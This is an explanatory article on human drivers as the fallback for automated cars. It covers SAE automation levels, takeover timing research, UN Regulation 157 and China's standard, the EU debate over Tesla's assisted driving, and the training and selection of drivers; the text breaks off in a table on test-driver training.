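# Human drivers as the fallback for automated driving: training, experience and the time an emergency allows

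## What it means for a person to be the fallback

In automated driving, the fallback is whoever or whatever must bring the vehicle to safety when the automated system cannot go on driving, for example because a sensor fails, the motorway ends or snow covers the lane markings. The fallback is a person in the driver's seat in most cars sold with some automation, and in many of the driverless vehicles that companies are testing. The type of automation determines what that person has to do and how much warning they get.

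SAE International, a body of vehicle engineers, publishes the usual classification of automated driving. Its *J3016* (2021) sets out six levels, from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where a system can drive anywhere a typically skilled person could. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the ones that matter for the fallback, and they are easiest to tell apart by the job they leave to the human.

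### Supervising, standing by, and testing

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, usually by combining lane centring with a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. The driver must watch the road throughout and correct the system as soon as it errs. The system recognises only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to notice whatever it misses, without a guaranteed warning. NatCen, a British social research institute, reviewed the evidence on driver assistance and found that people had a limited understanding of their own responsibilities and overestimated what the systems could do.

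At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within set conditions, such as dense motorway traffic. Mercedes-Benz has won German approval for a Level 3 system at up to 95 km/h on the Autobahn, according to *Driverless cars in London*, a briefing for the London Assembly (Lewis, 2026). While the system drives, the person may look away from the road to read, watch a film or do some other "non-driving task", but they must start driving again when the car issues a takeover request. SAE International calls this person the "fallback-ready user" and asks only that they be receptive, which is less demanding than monitoring, just as a person can hear a fire alarm without having watched it. After the request, a Level 3 system keeps driving for "at least several seconds".

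A Level 3 user may look away from the road but must still feel what the car is doing, because the user has to respond to evident faults even when the car issues no request to take over. If a front tyre bursts, the user is expected under the standard to feel the car pull to one side and steer it onto the shoulder. The user is not expected to notice glass falling out of a door mirror.

At Level 4 the system handles its own failures, again within set conditions. It might pull onto the hard shoulder, switch on the hazard lights and call for help. Anyone on board is a passenger and may sleep. A Level 4 car may well offer to hand back control when the motorway ends, but safety does not depend on anyone accepting.

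Companies that test Level 4 prototypes still often put a safety driver on board, a paid and trained person who intervenes when the system gets something wrong. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) calls this person an "in-vehicle fallback test driver", and AVSC, an industry consortium, has published best practice on selecting, training and overseeing them. Lewis notes that the British government's code of practice for trials requires somebody, inside or outside the vehicle, who is "ready, able, and willing" to resume control. A prototype with a safety driver still counts as Level 4 rather than Level 2, because the level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do. But the safety driver's work is much closer to a Level 2 driver's than to a Level 3 user's, because the safety driver has to watch the road and may get no warning before having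 to intervene.

Marketing departments like to advertise automation levels between those defined in J3016, such as "Level 2-Plus". The chair of the committee behind J3016 told the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), "There are no in-betweens!" That is correct by definition, but the levels describe a job without measuring how well anybody does it. Under J3016, a Level 3 user who has dozed off is still the fallback.

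For that case the vehicle may have a last resort, a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is its own move to a safer state when nobody takes over. Every Level 4 system must have one. A Level 3 car may be able to park itself when there is a clear shoulder alongside, and have no such option where there is none. Some Level 3 cars will brake to a halt in their own lane with the hazard lights on, which beats driving on blind but leaves a stationary car in moving traffic. (SAE International has a separate term for that stop, "failure mitigation", though the international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres covers in-lane stops as well.)

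### One takeover from start to finish

A Level 3 car is travelling at 90 km/h on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads on a phone. A crash scene blocks the lane 200 metres ahead, and the system cannot steer round it. Without braking, the car would reach the crash scene in eight seconds.

A takeover begins when the car issues a takeover request. Lewis reports that both the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, and the UK Department for Transport want these requests to combine sound, light and vibration. The person looks up from their phone to the road, puts the phone down, and moves their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. They then have to work out which lanes are open, how fast the gap ahead is closing and whether anything is coming up behind. Next, they choose between braking and changing lane, make the first deliberate movement of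 the wheel or a pedal, and complete the manoeuvre. Finally, they return to ordinary driving, at a steady speed in the middle of a lane.

The steps of a real takeover can overlap, since a driver can check a mirror while reaching for the wheel. In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and divided the process into three stages. In the orientation stage, the driver reacts more or less instinctively. In the initialisation stage, the driver takes in information and begins a conscious action. The execution stage lasts until the manoeuvre is over.

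Most of the difficulty in taking over from an automated system lies in understanding the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between takeover situations, perhaps because reaching for the controls is close to a reflex. Having both hands on the wheel is therefore weak evidence that a driver understands what is happening.

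### Out of the loop

A driver who is reading a phone lacks situation awareness, which is a current picture of what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People driving by hand update that picture all the time, mostly without noticing, but a driver who is reading lets it go out of date and has to rebuild it after the request to take over.

Researchers describe such a person as "out of the loop", the loop being the constant cycle of looking, steering and seeing the result. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, found that their field often used the phrase without agreeing on its meaning, and proposed definitions based on whether the driver is in physical control and how closely the driver is monitoring the situation. A driver who steers and watches is in the loop, one who watches while the car steers is on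 the loop, and one who does neither is out of the loop.

The Level 2 driver and the safety driver should stay on the loop, while the Level 3 user is allowed to leave it. People do not always follow these rules, and NatCen lists lower attention and situation awareness among the problems of drivers using assistance systems they should be supervising. In the Munich doctoral thesis *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Radlmayr (2020) accepts that drivers are likely to lose situation awareness once they leave the loop, but considers the loop concept better for explaining a takeover afterwards than for predicting how quickly or how well a given driver will respond.

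### Time budget, takeover time and takeover quality

The time budget is the number of seconds between the takeover request and the point at which the person must be in control. In the example it is eight. (UK law has its own words for these things: in the *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), Part 1 of the Automated Vehicles Act, the request is a "transition demand" and the budget a "transition period".)

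Takeover time runs from the request to the person's first real steering or pedal input. If the person reading the phone first turns the wheel after three seconds, the takeover time is three seconds, and five seconds or 125 metres remain to complete the lane change. A takeover time within the budget is therefore necessary for a safe outcome but doesn't guarantee one. Radlmayr divides the time a driver needs to intervene by the time budget. The driver is unavailable as a fallback when this ratio exceeds one, so the same person can be available for one event but not another, even if equally alert in both.

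Researchers disagree about what counts as a driver's first real input. Cao and colleagues found that the most common threshold is a two-degree turn of the steering wheel or a tenth of the brake pedal's travel, but some experimenters have set the steering threshold as low as a quarter of a degree or as high as ten degrees. Thirty of the 71 papers timed how long people took to switch the automation off, which is a different measure. A driver who leans on the wheel may count as having taken over in one study but not in another, so average times from different studies should be compared with care.

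Takeover quality is how well the person drives after taking over. A common measure is time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. For a car travelling at 90 km/h, 50 metres from a stationary car, it is two seconds. Other measures include how far the car wanders within its lane and how hard the driver brakes or swerves. Only seven of the 71 papers counted collisions, so most of what researchers know about quality concerns how close drivers came to a collision and how smoothly they drove. Radlmayr adds that there is no agreed threshold between a good takeover and a bad one. A quick response doesn't necessarily mean a good takeover, because drivers with very little time may respond sooner but drive worse, as Liang and colleagues point out.

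### With notice, at short notice, and with none

Lewis quotes the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) on the difference between planned and unplanned requests for the driver to take over. A planned handover happens at a predictable point, such as a motorway exit, so the car can give early notice. The driver can finish reading a paragraph, look around and take the wheel in ordinary traffic.

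Things like roadworks, bad weather or debris falling from a truck cause unplanned requests, some of which leave little time. Liang and colleagues classify a situation as highly urgent when a collision is eight seconds away or less, moderately urgent between eight and fifteen seconds, and low in urgency beyond that. The crash scene in the example is just inside the highly urgent class.

A silent failure is an automation failure or error that comes with no takeover request. The system might follow an old lane marking towards a barrier, or fail to detect a stopped vehicle and keep driving. Without a request, researchers measure takeover time from the critical event itself, and the driver must use part of the available time to notice that something is wrong.

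For the Level 2 driver and the safety driver this is the ordinary case, which is why they have to watch. A Level 3 user who is reading a book would feel a tyre burst, but if the sensors miss an obstacle, the user has no realistic chance of seeing it in time. Level 3 therefore depends on the system detecting when it cannot handle a situation.

### How researchers study takeovers

The international standards body ISO has published a common set of concepts for driver performance that researchers can apply in driving simulators, on test tracks and on public roads (ISO, 2020), though they will miss something different in each setting.

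Most of the evidence comes from simulators, where an experimenter can safely show every participant the same stranded car at the same moment, with the same traffic alongside. But participants know they are safe, so simulator studies cannot show how people behave when they really fear a crash, and cheaper simulators reproduce little or none of the physical feel of a swerving car. On a test track, people brake and steer a real vehicle, but the obstacle is usually a soft dummy, there is little or no other traffic, and participants have some reason to expect a surprise because they know they are in an experiment.

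In a Wizard-of-Oz study, the participant travels on a public road in a car that seems to drive itself but is driven by a hidden human. The traffic is real, and the participant may relax as they would in their own car. But staging a near-collision among other road users would be irresponsible, so these studies mostly cover calm handovers. They also can't be used to study how a real automated system fails, because a competent human is doing the driving.

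Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. But the real-car figures they cite come from manufacturers' test programmes, where the driver's job was to watch the system, so the type of driver differs as well as the setting. A session of an hour or two, in any of these settings, is also weak evidence of how a driver would respond to a first emergency after months of uneventful driving.

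### Who can do the job

There are four views about which drivers, if any, carmakers, regulators and other road users can depend on as the fallback. The first is that no driver is dependable once a machine has taken over the driving, so the vehicle must provide its own fallback. The second is that ordinary licence holders will cope if the warning comes early enough. The third is that users can do the job once they have been trained to keep up their awareness and attention. Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) take this view in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*. The fourth is that the job should be reserved for selected professionals. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) now provides an examination for this sort of driver.

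## Whether ordinary drivers can be relied on: the two opposed views

A driving licence does not show whether its holder can stop driving for forty minutes and then start again in an emergency, and engineers and regulators have come to opposite conclusions about whether ordinary drivers can. Those who would accept any licence holder require the car to give an early warning, check that the person is awake and in the seat, and stop by itself if nobody responds. United Nations vehicle rules already take this approach, and China is about to make a version of it compulsory.

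### The irony of automation

The case against relying on a human fallback is older than automated cars. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about people who supervise automatic control in industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because human operators are slow and make mistakes, but that they can automate only what they can specify in advance. The operator is left with whatever was too difficult to specify, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

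People are bad at monitoring for long periods. Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance in which even well-motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Adding an alarm does not fully solve the problem, because somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

Taking over is even harder. Manual skill and knowledge of how the process behaves both fade without use. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Better automation makes takeovers rarer, which leaves the operator less prepared for them. And because the machine usually fails when conditions are abnormal, an out-of-practice operator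 has to do something unusual and do it well.

To keep operators' skills up, Bainbridge suggested letting them run the plant by hand for a short time on each shift or, failing that, giving them practice on a simulator. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training. Her argument supports the claim that no driver is a dependable fallback only if motorists won't get such training, or if a car leaves too little time for it to help.

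In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (2016), Stephen Casner, Edwin Hutchins and Don Norman drew on decades of aviation research and expected the problems of automated cockpits to reappear in cars: wandering attention, misplaced trust and fading skill. But drivers have far less training than airline pilots, and usually far less time to work out what has gone wrong.

Some steps in Bainbridge's argument apply to cars better than others. People who let the car drive on the motorway still drive by hand through town, so they keep some practice. They also don't need a quarter of an hour to understand what is happening on a motorway. And drivers may have to take over when nothing has gone wrong, for example at a motorway exit. The argument is strongest for rare, abrupt failures, which are the ones an emergency fallback is for.

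### Why Google gave up on driver fallback

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, changed its approach partly because of how its own staff behaved in an internal trial. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues) describes the trial, which ran in 2012 and 2013. Google lent cars to employees who had not worked on the self-driving system. The system kept the car in its lane on freeways, and the employee had to watch it continuously and step in when necessary. The employees had two hours of training on what the system could and could not do, and they knew that it was experimental and that the company was monitoring them.

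The cameras recorded people using their phones and other devices, and taking their hands off the wheel for long stretches. Some had microsleeps, and some slept at the wheel for extended periods. Incautious behaviour occurred in 11 per cent of drives shorter than fifteen minutes and in 66 per cent of those longer than thirty. This pattern was evident within two weeks of continued use. By the end of the trial, every participant had been clearly inattentive at some point.

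Favaro and colleagues give this as one reason the company turned to Level 4. They connect it with Bainbridge's irony: as automation improves, drivers pay less attention and become less able to resume control. They add that researchers still need to measure the size of the effect in driving.

The trial is good evidence about supervision, since people who knew they were on camera might have been expected to behave better than the public would. It is weaker evidence about Level 3, because the employees had a Level 2 driver's job. Some of what they were filmed doing, such as looking at a phone, would be allowed at Level 3, though sleeping would not. Waymo also sells rides in cars with no driver, so its conclusion suits its commercial interest. It still uses safety drivers in its test vehicles, so in practice it treats some people as reliable enough for some purposes.

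### A warning, a check and a car that stops

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the most detailed version of the opposite view. It sets the conditions for approving systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without help from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation originally limited them to 60 km/h. The 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h, but only if the car can change lanes by itself during a minimal risk manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

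Much of Regulation 157 concerns what the car must do without the driver's help. It must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which the system operates. In the earlier example, a person is reading a phone at 90 km/h with a crash scene 200 metres ahead. Stopping within that distance takes mild, steady braking of about 1.6 m/s², and a car approved under the regulation would have to do this whether or not the person looked up.

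If a collision is so close that braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent it, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre. It brakes as hard as the car can, if necessary, and may also swerve. It can even put off handing over control until the danger has passed. For a slower car that cuts in ahead, there is a formula. The system must avoid the collision if the other car holds its speed, if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and if the time to collision as it enters the lane is greater than

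*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the speed at which the gap is closing. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² only just prevents contact, and the 0.35 seconds leaves room for a short delay. At a closing speed of 36 km/h the total is about 1.2 seconds. No reader could put down a phone and brake in that time, and the regulation doesn't ask anyone to.

Takeover requests are for less urgent problems. Before a planned handover, the car must issue the request early enough to stop in time if the driver does not respond. If the handover is unplanned, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The request combines a visual signal with sound or vibration, and any film on the car's own screen stops at once. Within four seconds the request must intensify and include vibration. The car keeps driving throughout, and in normal circumstances it must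 wait at least ten seconds before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Taking hold of the wheel counts as answering the request to take over only if the system also confirms that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, or has their head turned mainly towards the driving task. The driver can also regain control by steering firmly, or by using a pedal with a hand on the wheel.

The car must also monitor the driver between takeover requests. It must issue a request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls, each within the past thirty seconds.

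| Seconds since the driver last seemed available | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 | Treats the driver as unavailable and gives a distinctive warning |
| 45 | Issues a takeover request |
| 49 | Makes the request more insistent, with vibration |
| 55 | May begin a minimal risk manoeuvre |

At 130 km/h the car covers nearly two kilometres in those 55 seconds, with the system still driving. The manoeuvre is a controlled stop with the hazard lights on, braking at no more than about 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes around nine seconds and 160 metres. The car must choose the least risky stopping place it can reach. If it cannot reach the shoulder, it stops in its own lane.

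Under these United Nations rules, then, an ordinary driver is rarely the last defence against a crash, but there are two exceptions. The first is a severe failure, such as the loss of the power supply or the brakes. In that case the ten-second wait no longer applies, and the system may be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements. It need only "aim at" a safe handover, so this is when the driver matters most. The second is a silent failure, in which the system does not recognise that it has to hand over. Carmakers must build systems that recognise every situation that requires a handover, but no approval test can cover them all.

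### China's standard and the global regulation

China published its own compulsory standard, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026. It covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems and will replace a voluntary 2024 standard on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, and the standard specifies when it must use a minimal risk strategy. A Level 3 car must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over, according to *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) in the newspaper Beijing Business Today. Carmakers must tell buyers plainly what the system can do, what its limits are and when the driver's role changes.

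So China, like the UN, has kept the ordinary driver as the fallback and relies on monitoring. A camera can detect whether a driver's eyes are open, but it is much harder to tell whether the driver would understand the road if they looked up.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems. China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan led the work. According to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026), the regulation applies mainly to manufacturers, who must run a safety management process, document the case that their product is safe, test it from end to end and manage its safety on the road. The UN has a companion regulation for approving vehicles with such systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a proposal to exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157 if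 its maker already holds approval under the newer rules, so the ten-second rule may not remain the only route to market.

China's first Level 3 approvals, like Mercedes-Benz's in Germany, are for narrow uses. In December 2025 China allowed two Level 3 models onto public roads. According to China Daily, a Changan saloon may drive itself in a single lane at up to 50 km/h, in congestion on certain Chongqing expressways, and an Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on designated Beijing highways. These limits make the driver's job easier, because a car that stops in its lane is less dangerous in a 50 km/h traffic jam than on a fast, open motorway. Ji Xuehong, a Chinese industry researcher, told 蔺 that he expected Level 3 to reach large-scale use between late 2026 and 2027.

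A draft traffic law in China would shift responsibility for a violation or a crash to the carmaker while Level 3 functions are active, according to Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*. That would give carmakers a reason to be cautious about where the system may operate. The meaning of "active" would also matter a great deal. Under Regulation 157 the system is still driving during the seconds after a takeover request, and a carmaker that is liable for that period might want to shorten it.

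### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

At Level 2, the same disagreement has become a political fight over whether the European Union should approve Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system steers, brakes and changes lanes in towns as well as on motorways.

UN Regulation 171 usually governs such systems. UNECE (2024), the UN body behind it, treats them as Level 2, so the driver must supervise throughout. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, notes that systems already on the market generally require hands on the wheel, although regulators can approve hands-off driving on motorways. Tesla's system does not require the driver's continuous physical participation and does not fully comply with Regulation 171, so the Dutch vehicle authority approved it in April 2026 under an exemption procedure, at first only for the Netherlands.

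That authority, RDW, bases its case on the driver. The car is "not self-driving", the driver remains responsible, and sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel at once. Inattentive drivers get warnings and eventually a temporary lock-out. RDW first argued that this strict, continuous monitoring makes the system safer than other driver assistance. Its later *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary debate in June, says only that the system is "at least as safe".

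Before the approval, Tesla's testing included more than 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers, Electrek (2026) reported. Tesla says the software was trained on billions of kilometres of real driving. RDW did over 1,000 test runs of its own, had its data experts review Tesla's statistics, and compared Teslas driven with the system against recent Teslas without it. After the approval, RDW asked for safety reports monthly instead of yearly. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

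That last figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. It averages about 600 kilometres per car, which many owners drive in a few weeks, and the authority did not explain which incidents it counts as relevant. Fatal crashes are also so rare that countries usually measure them per billion kilometres. The figure is some evidence against the system being obviously dangerous from the first day, but the sceptics worry mainly about drivers who have stopped expecting trouble.

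The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, pressed that point in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), a letter to the European Commission. ETSC asked how the Dutch authority had assessed overreliance and misuse over days, weeks and months of use, how quickly people react when their hands are off the wheel, and what the car does if the driver is holding a phone. It also pointed to the United States, where accident investigators had just found that overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes, and where regulators were investigating whether Tesla's software fails to warn drivers when glare blinds its cameras. If so, a driver who has had little to do would have to notice the failure without a warning.

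RDW replies that American and European versions of the software are not comparable. ETSC accepts that they differ but still considers the American findings relevant. That seems right for findings about people, since a Dutch driver's attention probably drifts much as an American's does, even if the software is better. ETSC also objects to the procedure, saying that a closed committee would in effect be deciding to allow hands-off driving in towns and on country roads, because the Commission would then have to propose changes to Regulation 171 itself.

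National officials had more practical doubts. A Finnish regulator asked whether Tesla was really introducing hands-free driving on icy 80 km/h roads, and a Swedish investigator was surprised that the system could exceed the speed limit, according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Tesla has since dropped the name Full Self-Driving and reduced how far the system may exceed the speed limit from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. Drivers now get attention warnings sooner and must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026).

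As of 5 December 2026, the EU had not voted on Tesla's assisted-driving system. The committee's discussion had been postponed to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that France, once among the loudest critics, will vote in favour. About a dozen countries, not including Germany, had already accepted the system nationally. If the proposal fails, Jakobi writes, those national approvals lapse after six months.

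### Where the two views part

The sceptics and the drafters of Regulation 157 agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Neither would rely on a driver who is reading a phone to react when another vehicle suddenly cuts in, and both expect some drivers not to respond to a takeover request. They have little to disagree about when the car can detect its own problem and stop somewhere safe, because the driver is then needed only to avoid a wait on the hard shoulder.

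The two views differ once the car cannot make itself safe. It may have to stop but have nowhere to do so except a lane of fast traffic. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two American cases from October 2025 in which Teslas with driver assistance switched on stopped on freeways. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla has withheld its account of why the cars stopped, and neither was a Level 3 car making a minimal risk manoeuvre as Regulation 157 defines it, but the cases show that stopping in a live lane can be fatal. A person who takes over promptly and drives on may prevent such a crash, so it matters a great deal how many drivers can do that within ten seconds, and how well.

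In a severe failure the driver may not get the ten seconds, and in a silent one the driver gets no request at all. Supporters of the human fallback have to show that good engineering makes such failures very rare, or that drivers cope with enough of them. Sceptics reply that a carmaker able to show that they are very rare has nearly built a Level 4 car and might as well finish it. This argument is persuasive for a manufacturer that can afford to do so, but less so for a regulator deciding whether to allow a traffic-jam system that may be safer than a tired commuter, even if its human fallback is unreliable.

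At Level 2 the argument is narrower, because both sides agree that the driver must catch the system's mistakes. The Dutch authority treats a driver with eyes on the road and free hands as ready to do so. Favaro and colleagues cite research suggesting that gaze and hand position are incomplete measures of engagement, which must also include understanding the need to act. If this is right, a driver could pass all of the car's monitoring checks and still respond too late.

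## Whether the answer is training for everyone or a job for professionals

Driver monitoring can't show whether a driver has ever practised taking over. Some researchers and officials therefore want everyone who uses an automated system to be trained, and perhaps to pass a test. Companies that test driverless vehicles prepare people much more thoroughly, but they do this only for a small number of people whom they select, pay and supervise.

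### What a driving licence leaves out

A driving test shows whether a candidate can steer, brake and judge traffic while doing all of the driving. A Level 3 user also has to understand what the system is doing and manage the changes of control. Ordinary training and examinations cover neither skill, as Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) point out in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*

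The argument applies to professional drivers too. In 2006 the Dutch researchers Brookhuis and de Waard tested 25 bus drivers in a simulator. They concluded that a conventional licence should not automatically entitle anyone to drive a semi-automated vehicle, and that applicants should have to pass a test that includes a simulator, as pilots do. Calvert, Parkin and colleagues (2019) describe the study in *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses*, a review from the University of the West of England.

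Licensing officials in North America have moved cautiously. Their association, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), publishes voluntary advice for states and provinces. Its *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) recommend that driving lessons and the written test cover automation, and that lessons include practice on the road if the car has driver assistance. AAMVA still listed this edition among its resources as of June 2026.

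In the practical test, by contrast, candidates may keep safety systems such as automatic emergency braking switched on, but may not use "convenience" systems such as cruise control or automatic parking. They must drive by hand even if the vehicle can drive itself. These rules are reasonable if the purpose is to show that someone can drive without help, but they allow a candidate to pass without demonstrating a takeover from automation.

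AAMVA also advises against creating a special licence endorsement for automated vehicles "at this time". States might create incompatible endorsements, which would cause problems when people move and exchange their licences. Without an endorsement, however, new test questions reach only people who take the licence test, so somebody who passed in 1995 can buy a car with automation without having to learn anything about it.

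### Leaving it to the carmaker

Officials mostly look to carmakers and dealers to train people who already have a licence. AAMVA wants these companies to offer training on what the system can do, how to switch it on and off, how to stay engaged and what to do in an emergency. It does not accept the owner's manual as a substitute.

China has gone further, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*. After several fatal crashes involving driving automation, the Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025 that require carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. In Britain, the Department for Transport suggested training methods in 2021, including lessons in the car, demonstrations at the point of sale, online courses and simulators.

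Wang and colleagues add that there are no widely agreed standards for this training, so a five-minute talk in a showroom and an afternoon in a simulator could both count. American transport agencies do have some guidance in the National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025), which covers how to design teaching materials and uses adaptive cruise control as a worked example.

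### Eight driving assessors in traffic jams

Before motorists can be tested on takeovers, someone has to decide what counts as a competent takeover. Bazilinskyy and colleagues, one of whom works for the Dutch driving-test organisation CBR, asked people who train driving examiners. In November 2024 they took ten of these trainers out in Dutch traffic jams, and they analysed eight of the drives because sound recording failed on the other two.

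Each assessor sat at a mock driving position in the back of a Renault Espace. A screen showed the live view through the windscreen, two smaller screens replaced the door mirrors, and a dummy steering wheel copied the movements of the real one. A professional driver, out of sight in front, did all the driving. The assessors knew that the automated system was simulated. They switched it on and off with two buttons on the dummy wheel, but this never gave them control of the car, so the study cannot show how quickly or how well they would have driven after a takeover.

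The assessors could switch the system on when traffic slowed to 60 km/h, and could then look away from the road. An experimenter issued the takeover requests using a hidden keyboard. The display turned orange for a non-urgent request and red for an urgent one, with a sound in both cases. Reasons for a request included roadworks, tunnels, nearby motorcycles and a gap of more than five seconds to the car in front, and some requests came at random. For motorway exits, the assessors had to take over without a request.

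The drives lasted 73 minutes on average, not counting practice. Across all eight there were 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, and the assessors also took over 43 times on their own initiative. The number of these voluntary takeovers depended partly on the experimenter. Two of the four experimenters more often let an awkward situation develop, such as a long gap ahead, and their passengers stepped in a lot.

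The assessors said what they were thinking as they went along. The researchers used a large language model to sort the transcribed comments into five themes, then checked the quotations against the recordings themselves. Three other models produced between four and eight themes, with much the same content.

When a takeover request came, the assessors immediately checked their mirrors to see how much room they had. They also wanted to know the reason for the request and were puzzled when they couldn't see one. "Why does he ask that?" said one. They often took over voluntarily because the system was driving too timidly, leaving gaps that would annoy other drivers or failing to move over in good time. They also had to check that control had actually changed, since one of them pressed the buttons too early and got no response.

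Above all, the assessors kept watching the road, although they didn't have to. "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work," one said. One man glanced at his phone, but that was rare. Another assessor found that his hands went to the buttons "automatically" at a red warning, perhaps before he was fully prepared. This fits the earlier evidence that getting physically ready is the easy part of a takeover.

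From this, Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that an examiner could assess whether a candidate:

- looks all round the car after a request, before steering or braking
- works out the reason for the request, or at least looks for one
- takes over unprompted when the system is obstructing other traffic
- checks which mode the car is in and handles the controls reliably.

The examiner could judge the candidate's attention between requests by watching them or asking for a running commentary. But a Dutch driving test lasts only about 30 minutes, which is too short to show whether somebody would stay alert through a long, dull journey, so the researchers think training would have to deal with that problem. They also suggest that drivers should have to show they can actively supervise a system before they are allowed to use one that lets them look away, much as pilots must master flying by hand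 before they learn advanced autopilots.

This is an odd standard for Level 3, where the user need not watch the road. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission take the same view of users of self-driving vehicles in Britain. A test based on the assessors' habits would therefore examine candidates on what a Level 2 driver has to do. It could still be useful, since many more people have Level 2 cars, but it would provide little evidence of how a candidate returns to driving after watching a film for twenty minutes.

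The assessors also recognised that they were unusual. One attributed his alertness to his profession, and another thought that ordinary drivers would check their mirrors less. So the study shows what experts would reward in a test, but not whether drivers who behave this way have fewer crashes. The all-round look may even be the wrong habit in some emergencies. A driver with eight seconds has time for it, but with only two it is probably better to brake first.

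### Would motorists take the training, and remember it?

A weakness of training for everyone is that many people won't do it. AAMVA notes that drivers have to be interested and find the time, and that carmakers, dealers and insurers have to cooperate, and it suggests incentives. Borrowed and rented cars make the problem worse, because the person driving may never have met the dealer. Even a conscientious owner's knowledge can suddenly go out of date, because carmakers can change how the automation works with a software update.

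Lessons inside the car would solve part of this problem. A carmaker could keep the system locked until the person in the seat had completed a short course, and require part of the course again after a software change. Everyone who used the system would then have taken the course, though the requirement would annoy some drivers.

Maintaining drivers' skills is harder. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that drivers may need periodic practice, but motorists have no employer to send them on a refresher course, and an on-screen quiz doesn't let them practise the physical skills. Experiments have measured how training affects actual takeovers.

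A licensing authority may also wonder whether a Level 3 test is worth setting up yet. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, some carmakers have recently paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and narrow operating conditions. Some plan to bring Level 3 back or go straight to Level 4. Teaching drivers to supervise Level 2 systems is more pressing.

### How the industry picks and trains its test drivers

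Most of these difficulties disappear when the fallback is an employee, because an employer can require training and check that it worked. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) sets out how developers think they should do this. It is voluntary and applies to people who supervise Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles under test, so it sets no standard for Level 3 users.

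Candidates need at least three years' driving experience, a licence for the type of vehicle and no serious traffic offence in the previous three years. They take a driving assessment and a drug test, and a felony within the period covered by the background check disqualifies them. The consortium also uses interviews and questionnaires to look for people who like new technology but are "not naively confident" in it, and who keep expecting failures even after a long run of successes.

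Training then goes through several stages, with examinations in between:

| Stage | What the trainee does |
|---|---|
| Manual driving | Learns traffic law, vehicle handling, evasive manoeuvres and ways of staying alert, in class and on a closed course, then drives by hand in the kind of traffic where the tests will take place |
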